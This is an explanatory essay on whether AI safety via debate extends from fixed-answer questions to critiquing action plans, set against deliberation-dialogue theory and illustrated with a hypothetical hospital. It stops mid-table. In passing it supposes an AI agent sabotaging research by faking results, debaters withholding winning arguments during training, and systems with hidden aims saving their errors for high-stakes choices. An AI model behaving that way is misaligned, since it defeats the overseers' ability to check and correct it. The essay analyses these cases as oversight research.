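# How critique of action plans differs from debate over questions with fixed answers

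## How debate works and what is different about a plan

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue opposing positions before a judge, who picks the winner. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model and can know less about the subject than the debaters. Researchers hope that each debater will find the errors in the other's case and explain them clearly enough for a much less capable judge to see them. They intend to use debate mainly in training, where a system that debates a copy of itself many times should learn to give answers that hold up under criticism.

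Most debate theory concerns questions that have a correct answer. But people also want AI to help them choose what to do, and a plan is not true or false in the way an answer is. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
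3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each debater tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". Each debater chooses which answer to defend, unlike a lawyer or a student in a debating contest, who is assigned a side. After training, the operators can stop at step two and take the answer, because the prospect of a debate has already shaped the system's answers.

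Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice goes first and recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can think of nothing else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate deliberately leaves out many considerations, such as the quality of the beaches and how warm Alaska gets in summer. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show to anybody, and a debate follows one path down it. If both debaters are strong and each picks the line most likely to win, the path they take is evidence about all the paths they didn't take, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about which opening move was better. For the same reason,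 a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has admitted defeat.

Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in the debate game is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might point to, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues presented the claim as a hypothesis to test, and testing continues. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges.

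Theorists have turned the hope into two guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states them for a game in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, Alice can always win by playing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by playing honestly, whatever Alice does. A useful method needs both, because a judge who always sided with Alice would give perfect completeness but no protection against false claims. Soundness has been harder to secure, because a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument so tangled that an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently find the flaw in it. The theorems that avoid this problem cover only some kinds of question.

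Both guarantees also require the argument to end at a claim the judge can settle directly. Alice supports her claim with smaller claims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and Alice breaks that one down in turn, until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. This is called the leaf claim because it sits at the end of a branch of the tree. If the judge gets it wrong, the earlier narrowing doesn't help. Sometimes the judge lacks the information to decide at all. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin.

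### Where criticism of plans comes in

Irving and colleagues had actions in mind from the start. They describe the game as starting from "a question or proposed action", and one of their sample questions is whether to interview a job candidate. For a robot that acts in many steps, they suggest holding one debate per action. Their vacation example is also a choice between two plans, but they simplify the choice by assuming that the judge can rank any two destinations, so there is a best destination for the debaters to find. The example then works much like a fixed-answer question, meaning one whose correct answer does not depend on who judges it or on what anyone does afterwards.

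Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, proposed in 2023, gives a fuller picture of how AI systems might criticise plans. It divides a large task, on the scale of building a factory or developing a drug, among several roles instead of handing it to a single AI agent that plans and acts on its own. Several generative models receive the goal and each produces different plans. Other systems compare and criticise the plans. Still others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while monitors watch the results and people revise the plan as the work proceeds. The systems that put plans forward are proposers and the systems that argue against them are critics, though one system may be both, since any capable model could fill any role.

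In the 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler has people make the choice, advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of the whole position, keeps this arrangement and also asks the advisers to clarify trade-offs. Most proposals are discarded, and the scheme's safety depends heavily on the critics. If they are numerous and different enough, any one of them might expose a deceptive proposal, so a conspiracy would have to include them all.

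The open agency model lacks the fifth step of the debate game. Drexler has critics compete, but he does not specify a payoff under which the honest critic wins. The guarantees from debate could fill that gap if they hold for plans.

### A hospital and its records

A made-up case helps show why they might not. A hospital must replace its records system. Plan A switches every ward to the new system in one weekend. Plan B switches wards one at a time over a year, while both systems run. Plan C patches the old system and postpones the replacement. Suppose everyone at the hospital accepts the following rankings.

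| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |
| Speed | A | B | C |

Plan B is the safest because it keeps the old system as a fallback, and Plan A is the riskiest because it exposes every patient at once to whatever goes wrong. Plan C is the cheapest because it only patches the old system, while Plan B is the most expensive because it runs two systems for a year. Plan A is the fastest, finishing by Monday morning, and Plan C ranks last on speed because it doesn't deliver a new system. Each plan therefore ranks first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third.

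A different question about the same hospital is whether its contract with its present supplier allows early termination. Alice says yes, and cites a clause that permits termination on ninety days' notice. Bob replies that a later amendment removed the clause. Alice answers that nobody signed the amendment. The judge can check this leaf claim by looking for a signature on the page. Some real contracts are vague, but if this one is clear, the answer existed before the debate began and doesn't depend on who judges or which plan the hospital adopts.

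### Four differences

Suppose the hospital picks Plan B after a critic warned that Plan A's weekend switch would leave intensive care without medication charts by Sunday night. Nobody will find out whether the critic was right. What would have happened under Plan A is a counterfactual outcome, the result of a plan that no one carried out. Drexler's scheme would discard most proposals, so most criticism would concern outcomes of this sort. A wrong verdict about the contract, by contrast, can be corrected, because anyone can reopen the file next year. The missing outcomes also make debates about plans harder to test. Irving and Amanda Askell wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that without a separate source of truth there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the correct answer, and they advised researchers to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters already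 know. Chance adds another difficulty. Irving and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that a debater who describes how an uncertain process unfolds can choose the accidents so that each step is plausible while the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. A critic of Plan A could do this with a late delivery, a sick technician and a crowded emergency department. The natural reply is an equally plausible story in which the weekend goes smoothly, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left the right rules for such debates as an open problem.

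Even if everyone agreed on how many medication errors each plan would cause, what it would cost and when it would finish, the hospital would still have to choose. Someone must decide how much money it is worth spending to prevent one error, and the head nurse and the finance director may disagree about that without either of them having a fact wrong. Irving and Askell expected some disagreements to persist even in "reflective equilibrium", meaning the views people would reach after correcting their biases and thinking for as long as they liked. In such cases they wanted an AI system to find an action that is reasonable on either view, or else to hold off while people deliberate further. For the hospital, holding off looks a lot like Plan C, which is already one of the options in dispute. Lying also becomes harder to define. Debate experiments usually treat the debater with the incorrect answer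 as the liar, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) objects that lying requires the debater to believe the claim is false. When no answer is correct, the debater's belief is the only test left. Debaters who sincerely favour different plans could still lie about the facts, but neither lies by arguing for the plan they prefer, so the central claim gives no reason to expect one of them to beat the other on the choice itself.

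A judge can also settle the contract question without reading any other contract, but nobody can judge Plan B without considering the alternatives. Even if a critic proves that B is expensive, B might still be the right choice because A is dangerous and C is slow. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, and this is a large part of what keeps debates short. Every plan has flaws, so under that rule any plan that came under attack would lose. A critic of a plan instead has to weigh its flaws against those of the alternatives, which means arguing about several plans at once, perhaps including some that nobody has thought of yet. Comparing options two at a time works for the vacation question, where Alice can win only by opening with the best destination, since otherwise Bob will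 name a better one. But the hospital may have no best plan for Alice to open with, because the rankings contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two criteria out of three. Irving and colleagues allow a debater to argue that the options are too dissimilar to compare, and the judge should reward this if the opponent cannot answer it. That would be honest, but it would not help the hospital choose the records system it needs.

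Finally, a debate over a plan can end in a claim that the judge cannot look up. Alice says that Plan B is safe because the old system stays on as a fallback. Bob replies that staff will have to enter everything twice, and that tired people will skip one of the two. Alice proposes a daily check of the entries. Bob doubts that anyone will keep it up for a year. The leaf claim is now something like "ward managers will still be doing the daily check in month nine", and experienced nurses might well disagree about it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may differ. They argue that when someone breaks a hard fuzzy task into parts, some of the parts are likely to be fuzzy too, whereas the designers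 of current methods, including debate, assume that one person can judge every part clearly and correctly. Their example is deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI model is safe, and the question about the ward managers poses the same difficulty. They think breaking a problem up still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true for the research tasks they have in mind.

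## The view that a plan is one more answer to debate

On one view, the differences between plans and answers matter less than they seem to, because anyone can turn a plan into a question. "Should the hospital adopt Plan B?" has two possible answers, and two debaters can argue over them as they would over a question about the supplier's contract. Much debate theory takes this for granted. Irving and colleagues proposed one debate per action for a robot only because the robot can't work out its second action until it has taken the first. They also considered answers too long for a judge to read, which would include most serious plans. The debaters would show the judge only small parts of the plan. If one debater, Bob, had written a plan with bad consequences, the other, Alice, could warn the judge about them without revealing most of the plan.

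Go is the best example for this view. A move in Go is an action, it is good or bad only in comparison with the other moves, and nobody sees what would have happened after the moves a player rejected. Yet whether Black wins after a given move, if both sides then play perfectly, is a matter of fact. A beginner can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the best reply to that, and count the score when the game ends. Debate works here despite unseen outcomes and rival options because the rules fix what follows from each move and everybody agrees on what winning is. The case for treating plans as answers depends on how far these conditions also hold in a hospital.

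### From one round to many

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to make the comparison with games precise. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that takes a statement as input and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

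Without debate, H answers the question q alone and can solve only the problems in the class P, which are those a fast program can solve. If Alice can supply an x for H to check, the answer is yes when there is an x for which H(q, x) is true. H can then solve the problems in the class NP, which include many whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check, such as fitting classes into a timetable. A judge who receives a plan from a single adviser is in the same position as H here. She can approve plans she could never have devised, but only if she can see for herself that they are good.

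Next, Bob replies with y. Alice wins if there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true. She can now win even if the judge can't see that the plan is good, as long as Bob has no objection the judge would accept. But Bob's objection may be misleading, so Alice gets to answer it, and Bob gets to reply to her answer. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. The theorem is that if the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this kind.

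One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The correct counts are 15 and 10, so she has to overstate at least one of them to reach 26. Bob picks a half she overstated, Alice splits that half the same way, and after about seven rounds she is defending the claim that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge checks that number, finds that it is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. Counting directly would be easier for a range this small, but doubling the range adds only one round, so the same debate works for ranges too large for anyone to count.

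The halving trick also works for simulations. Alice states where a process will stand after a million steps and after half a million, Bob says which half of the story is false, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. So if a plan's consequences unfolded by fixed rules that everyone knew, a debate could settle where the plan would lead, and the judge would check one step. (If chance enters, the method fails, for the reason already given about debaters who pick convenient accidents.)

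This result is impressive, but it assumes a problem that already has a right answer for every input. The theorem then provides a judge to fit that problem. Go qualifies because its rules determine who has won. "Which plan should the hospital adopt?" becomes a problem of this sort only after someone has said what would make a plan the right one.

Bob also has to know which half of Alice's story is false, and finding out may take him far longer than it took her to invent it. This is why tangled arguments can beat an honest debater. In *Writeup*, a report on 2019 experiments with human debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues name such arguments as the next problem to solve. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

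### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge does far less. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

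The formal model of debate starts with a procedure, M, which is a list of step-by-step instructions. Some steps send a question to a judgement oracle, the mathematical stand-in for human judgement, and receive a reply. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or a camera reading. M may be extremely long. For example, it might require asking a careful person whether each of the ten thousand lines of an argument is correct. Running such a procedure with real people would be impractical, so the aim is to find M's result without running it in front of the judge.

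Completeness and soundness now refer to M's conclusion and get numbers. When M's conclusion is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, and when it is no, an honest Bob holds her chance of winning to s or less, as before whatever the other side does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. In the simplest version, where the oracle always gives the same reply to the same question, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. (Another version allows for replies that vary at random.)

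The protocol for the simplest version has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the entire run of M, down to its conclusion.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, consulting the oracle if the step calls for it. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

If M's conclusion is yes and Alice has copied the run faithfully, Bob has no wrong step to name. If M's conclusion is no and Alice has written yes, at least one of her steps must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to no. Bob can find the wrong step by running M himself and comparing. A longer argument adds only slightly to the judge's work, because its line numbers are longer.

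The judge never reads the rest of the document, so Alice could change an earlier line unnoticed once she knows which step Bob has attacked. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. A copy that doesn't know which step was attacked can't adjust its answers to defend that step. Barnes and colleagues had introduced cross-examination because their dishonest debaters kept claiming to have meant whatever was most convenient. It is easy to arrange with an AI model, since the operators can run the model again without the later messages. In theory, it also expands the set of problems the original game can decide from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

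An extension of this protocol covers plans. For many problems, M must be given both the question and a proposed solution to check, which complexity theorists call a witness. The answer to the question is yes if there is some witness that M would accept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think these are arguably the most important problems for safety, because they include the case where a model "proposes a plan w in natural language" and argues, step by step, that carrying it out will have the desired effect. In their theorem for this case, Alice first proposes the witness, and the debaters then follow the same three steps.

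If an acceptable plan exists and Alice has it, she can present it and win. If none exists, M would reject anything she presented, so her argument must contain a wrong step that Bob can identify. She also can't win with a bad plan when a good one exists, because M checks the plan she submitted. But M only accepts or rejects, so two acceptable plans would both win even if one were much better.

Suppose Alice submits Plan B to the hospital with a 400-line argument that no ward will ever be without its medication records. In line 212, she claims that one clerk can enter each night's admissions into both systems during a four-hour shift. This claim relies on line 90, where she gives the number of admissions as thirty, and line 140, where she allows ten minutes for each. Bob points to line 212 as the flaw. The judge reads the three lines, calculates that the work would take five hours, and rules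 against Alice. This takes a couple of minutes, and would take hardly any longer if the argument were ten times as long.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the fewest bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very few are needed even for complex problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also save human time during training by having the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, so that only the judge's questions go to real people. Once the system is in use, the debate continues without human judges, and the operators trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

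### What counts as correct

The theorem for plans proves that the judge will reach the same verdict as M, not that the plan will work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements "as defining what is correct".

Suppose Alice claims in one line of her argument that ward managers will still be doing the daily check in month nine. Bob points to that line, the judge consults the oracle, the oracle returns yes, and Bob loses. If the managers then stop checking in month four and a patient gets the wrong dose, the soundness guarantee still holds, because it rules out only plans that M would reject, and M would have accepted this one.

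Fixed-answer questions have the same gap, as a defender of the view can fairly point out. A judge can misread a signature on a contract, and if the theorem treats her reading as correct, the wrong side wins. But researchers can measure the gap for fixed-answer questions. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted puzzles with one clearly right answer, but several turned out to allow a reasonable case for another. With known answers, they could set a target for judges to pick the right one more than 90 percent of the time, after at most ten minutes. Nobody has such an answer key for the plans a hospital turned down.

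Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example plan makes the gap easy to miss. A researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The model writes a plan for reviewing the existing studies, justifies it, and then carries it out. M's instructions are to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to execute the plan. Execution therefore happens inside the debate, where Bob can object to any part of it, such as the decision to leave out a particular study. The hospital can't carry out Plan B inside a debate, so its debaters can only forecast the result.

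Zhang and colleagues treat correctness differently. In their model, a claim's truth doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and the person checking it may make mistakes. Their main example is a kind of plan, a conference schedule that an AI model presents as free of conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as that no speaker is due in two places at once, and checks some of them at random. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each correctly executed check has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the problem, regardless of how the AI model defends the schedule. This guarantee is about the schedule itself, but it requires Zhang and colleagues to exclude statements without a definite truth value. Their method can check whether a speaker is double-booked, but not whether a short conference is better than a cheap one.

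The theorem covers more plans if judgement defines correctness, but it still doesn't cover all of them, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument that careful people could have checked in full. A nurse with twenty years' experience may be right that a weekend switch would go badly but be unable to write down why, in which case her advice would lose the debate even though it was good.

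Those who treat plans as answers can reply that no better standard than human judgement is available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose "extremely extensive human reflection" as the standard, and Irving and Askell had already defended something similar in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some objective sense. They take no position on whether the second sort exists, but observe that nobody can yet train an AI system to aim for it. Developers can aim instead for the answer a person would give in reflective equilibrium, with all the world's knowledge to hand. If M comes close to this, then anyone who objects that M's approval doesn't make a plan work is asking for something that no hospital board or regulator can provide in advance either.

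This is a convincing answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a less convincing reason to trust M. Irving and Askell are unsure whether the idealised answer is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of mental processes, with reasoning playing only a limited part. M is also a long series of short judgements, and somebody has to show that these lead to the same answer as one person thinking for a century. Even all the knowledge in the world today doesn't include what ward managers will do in month nine.

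Errors in the short judgements could be serious, because a dishonest Alice has a strong incentive to build her argument around a false claim that the judge believes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

### A safety case with a tolerated error rate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take to rely on debate in a real setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a paper, after which the operators reset the data centre. The agent's actions are debated in the same way as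 its answers, with questions such as whether a step is "the right next action for answering this research question".

The safety case rests on four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, a point where neither could do noticeably better by changing its policy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use, because the operators keep training it on debates about its current work.
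4. The errors that remain are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim again involves M, which here is the complete tree of arguments and counterarguments, with a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. Buhl and colleagues split the claim into two parts. The first is that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M, and the second is that M's outputs are mostly true. The theorem for plans leaves out the second part, which Buhl and colleagues say developers must support with evidence, such as trial debates and comparisons in subjects like mathematics where the truth is known. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. To make it easier, they restrict the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. So even this safety case, which does apply debate to actions, would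 not cover the hospital's choice between a safer plan and a cheaper one.

The first claim is doubtful for a different reason. A debater might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. In a forum version of the paper, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) strongly expects a solution to need new techniques for looking inside the model. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is not very strong with current techniques.

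The fourth claim depends on arithmetic. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and at most one in a thousand is bad on average, the expected number of bad actions is at most ten. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible. If successful sabotage needed 200 bad actions, the chance of that many in one run would be at most one in twenty, even if errors clustered, and much lower if they didn't. The system's final paper also gets a stricter check, since it must pass several debates in a row. Buhl and colleagues call a setting like this low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before further training corrects the system.

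### One plan that nobody can undo

Suppose that instead of 10,000 small actions, the AI recommends a single plan, in which the hospital switches to a new system and erases the old one the next morning. The AI has an error rate of one in a thousand. That rate gives the chance that the plan is a mistake only if the plan is a typical draw from the questions used to calculate it. If one question in two thousand concerns something irreversible, the AI could get every one of those questions wrong and still have an overall error rate below one in a thousand, provided it made few other mistakes.

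A system with hidden aims might deliberately save its errors for the decisions that matter most. Buhl and colleagues make their worst-case assumption because they can't tell where the remaining errors will fall. More hopefully, they consider it plausible that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes would be most severe. They say the third and fourth claims don't hold for high-stakes uses, because one error may be enough to cause a disaster that later training can't undo. They suggest debating many candidate actions before carrying out any of them, which might restore the third claim but would only partly restore the fourth.

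The averages have two sources. Training produces debaters that play well on most questions, and prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, is sound only on average even in theory. Li and colleagues have since removed the second source with a protocol that covers the same problems and is sound for each individual claim. The theorem for plans does not introduce averages, because it holds for each question separately as long as the honest debater plays as it should.

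In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes among them. If it is more sensitive than a limit fixed in advance, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published studies support a claim, and both sides accept that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support don't support it, so a random pick from them has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. Li and colleagues would give this argument a sensitivity of 4. If the debate goes down three levels like this, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 300 runs would expose it with 99 percent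 probability. Bob doesn't need to know where the lie is. With 99 studies at each level, the full tree would have nearly a million leaf claims. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters might have to work through all of them, although the judge would check only one.

For a hospital about to do something irreversible, 300 small judgements would be well worth the effort. The bound applies to each claim separately, so Alice gains nothing by saving her lies for the most important plan.

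But the limit on sensitivity is hard for plans to meet, because they often need everything to go right. If the weekend switch is safe only when it succeeds in all forty wards, the argument has a sensitivity of 40, and three levels of such arguments would need tens of thousands of runs even to give Bob a good chance. The limit favors plans with backups, which is reasonable when nobody can undo the result. However, the judge's replies on the leaf claims still count as correct, so a plan that rests on a mistake the judge shares will pass all 300 runs.

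## The view that arguing about action is a different kind of argument

The debate theorems require a correct verdict for the judge to reach, even if it is correct only because human replies are counted as correct. According to a much older tradition, a choice has no correct verdict. Aristotle observed that people deliberate only about things they can bring about themselves. Nobody deliberates about the sunrise or the diagonal of a square, and no Spartan deliberates about how the Scythians should govern themselves. He wrote that "choice is not true or false", unlike an opinion about the diagonal.

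In *Choice Is Not True Or False* (2009), the Danish rhetoric scholar Christian Kock builds on that remark and objects to theories that treat all argument as a search for truth. The philosopher Frank Chouraqui says a similar view is the common one of practical argument, and cites Alvin Goldman's description of good argumentation as a "social quest for true belief and error avoidance". Kock argues against such theories in six steps.

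1. A choice affects several ends at once, such as wealth, health, honour and security.
2. A proposal that serves one end usually costs something on another. A new hospital treatment may help some patients but be so expensive that the hospital has to give up other worthwhile things.
3. Claims about a single end can be true or false. The treatment has a price, and people can be wrong about it.
4. There is no common measure, binding on everybody, for setting a gain on one end against a loss on another.
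5. Each person therefore has to weigh the reasons for herself, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.
6. Two people can therefore defend opposite choices, discuss everything there is to discuss, and both be entitled to keep their positions.

In the dispute over the supplier's contract, Bob's argument fails if nobody signed the amendment. But the cost of running two records systems for a year is still a reason against Plan B even when the hospital adopts it, so the finance director who pressed the point lost the vote without making a mistake.

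Kock's second argument is that a statement is meant to fit the world, whereas a proposal is meant to get people to make the world fit it. A government can decide that an atomic bomb should exist, but physicists could only argue about whether atoms exist. Kock concludes that calling a proposal true, or even probable, is a category mistake.

This second argument is weak on its own. "Let's adopt Plan B" has no truth value, but debaters could instead argue about "Plan B would serve the hospital best", which looks like an ordinary statement. Whether it is one depends on whether "best" has a definite meaning when the ends conflict, so the argument depends again on the fourth step. Kock supports that step mainly by appealing to what most people would accept, for example that not every political consideration can or should be converted into money. Philosophers dispute how much follows from the lack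 of a common measure.

Kock still thinks truth matters in arguments about action. In *Deliberative Rhetoric* (2017) he accepts that many issues mix truth and choice, and in *For Deliberative Disagreement* (2023) he insists that practical arguments need true premises. So if a debater understates the cost of Plan A by half, his opponent can refute the figure as he would in a factual debate. Completeness and soundness could still hold for claims like that one. But Kock rejects the inference from "every premise survived" to "this is the correct plan".

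Since neither side can prove its choice, Kock thinks both may fairly try to win the audience over with appeals to character and emotion as well as argument. That is tolerable among politicians, who are about equally persuasive and have to face the voters again. It is more worrying with AI advisers, because an AI debater may be far better at persuading than its judge is at scrutinizing its case. If all the facts were right but the judge picked Plan A because a debater made it sound courageous, Kock's argument provides no error for a debate protocol to catch.

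### Persuasion and deliberation

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe drew a related distinction in 1995, in a typology of dialogues that many computer scientists have since adopted. A persuasion dialogue starts when two sides disagree, and each tries to prove its own thesis from premises the other accepts. In a deliberation dialogue, the participants need to act. They start with no commitment to any option and look for the one that is best for the group.

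Persuasion and deliberation can both be about action. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) gives the example of people arguing online about whether colleges should ban fraternities. This is persuasion, because they have no power to ban anything. AI debaters arguing about a plan are in the same position, since the judge decides.

The same paper shows why the distinction matters with an example of three academics choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants the cheapest good food, and Jane wants food that is good and healthy. In the persuasion version, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and shows that it is good, healthy and no more expensive than the Italian restaurant, even with the taxi fare. George and Jane give in, as they should under the rules, because the Thai Palace meets their requirements, even if another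 restaurant might too. In the deliberation version, the three work out what they want from the evening instead of arguing for a particular restaurant. They settle on good food, atmosphere and wine, find that two restaurants qualify, and choose the Italian one because it is closer.

The same people, with the same tastes and the same restaurants to choose from, therefore eat in different places. The dinner is invented, and the first version would have been a closer contest if a second debater had spoken up for the Italian restaurant. But neither dinner party has gone wrong, whereas if two ways of discussing a contract give different answers, at least one of them has. Felton and Crowell found that the distinction also held in practice when they compared dialogues between novice and experienced arguers.

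McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007), in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, turned deliberation into a formal game with eight stages.

1. Open: someone raises a governing question, such as what the hospital should do about its records.
2. Inform: the participants discuss goals, constraints, relevant facts and the criteria for judging proposals.
3. Propose: they suggest options.
4. Consider: they comment on the options from different points of view.
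5. Revise: they change the options, the goals or even the question in response to the comments.
6. Recommend: someone puts one option forward for decision, and the others accept it or don't.
7. Confirm: the participants confirm that they accept it.
8. Close: the dialogue ends.

Participants can return to most stages as often as they like. In an earlier version of the model, *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) lets a participant state a preference between two options only after someone has evaluated both, so others can always challenge the grounds for a preference.

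The fifth stage differs most from debate. In a deliberation, the proposer of Plan A can answer the warning about intensive care's medication charts by letting that ward switch a month later than the others, which improves the plan without anyone losing. Walton, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, say that even abandoning a proposal counts as progress. In the debate game, changing one's answer means defeat, so the proposer has a reason to defend the original weekend switch and play down the danger. This rule is useful with the contract because it stops a liar from changing his answer, but with a plan it discourages the improvements that are the most useful result of criticism. Designers could allow revisions and hold a new debate on each revised plan, but they would then have to decide how to reward a critic whose objection improved the plan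 she was attacking.

Deliberation has a more serious gap: it relies on good faith. Hitchcock and colleagues expect participants to share their information and preferences, and if they won't, the discussion counts as a negotiation instead. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton mention that a participant might lie to gain an advantage, but set the possibility aside. Supervisors of AI advisers can't do that. The eight stages have no equivalent of soundness, so a proposer with hidden aims could follow them all impeccably while steering each revision slightly in its own favour.

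### Sixteen questions about Plan A

Work in this tradition also breaks an argument for a plan into parts that a critic can attack separately. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) propose a standard form: in circumstances R, we should perform action A, to reach new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V. An argument of this form creates a presumption in favour of the action. The presumption stands until someone asks a critical question that the proposer can't answer satisfactorily.

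Atkinson and colleagues distinguish S, G and V with the example of someone in Liverpool who plans to catch the 1.30 train to London to see a friend who is about to leave for Australia. If he wants to be in London by half past four (S), he could drive instead. If he wants to see the friend (G), he could go straight to the airport. If he wants to honour the friendship (V), a telephone call and an apology might be enough. A critic needs to know which of these he is after before she can suggest an alternative.

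The argument for Plan A could go as follows. The old records system keeps failing (R), so the hospital should switch every ward in one weekend (A). By Monday all the wards will be using the new system (S), which will end the failures (G) sooner than any other plan would (V, speed). The table lists the sixteen critical questions as they apply to this argument, groups similar ones, and marks which have a fact of the matter.

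| Critical question | Applied to Plan A | Fact of the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the stated circumstances possible, and are they true? (2 questions) | Does the old system fail as often as the proposer says? | Yes |
| Will the action produce the new circumstances, and the goal? (2) | Will every ward be running on Monday, and will the failures stop? | Yes |
| Is the action possible? (1) | Are enough technicians free that weekend? | Yes |
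| Are the new circumstances possible, and is the goal? (2) | Can the new system handle all the wards at once? | Yes |
| Is there another way to the same circumstances, or to the same goal? (2) | Could repairs stop the failures? | Yes |
| Is there another way to promote the same value? (1) | Would fixing the worst ward first bring relief as soon? | Partly |
| Does the action promote another value, or rule out an action that would? (2) | Does it rule out keeping the old system as a fallback? | Partly |
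| Does a side effect harm this value, or another one? (2) | Would a failed weekend cause delays, or endanger patients? | Partly |
| Does the goal really promote the value? (1) | Is the switch fast if staff need six months to learn the system? | Partly |
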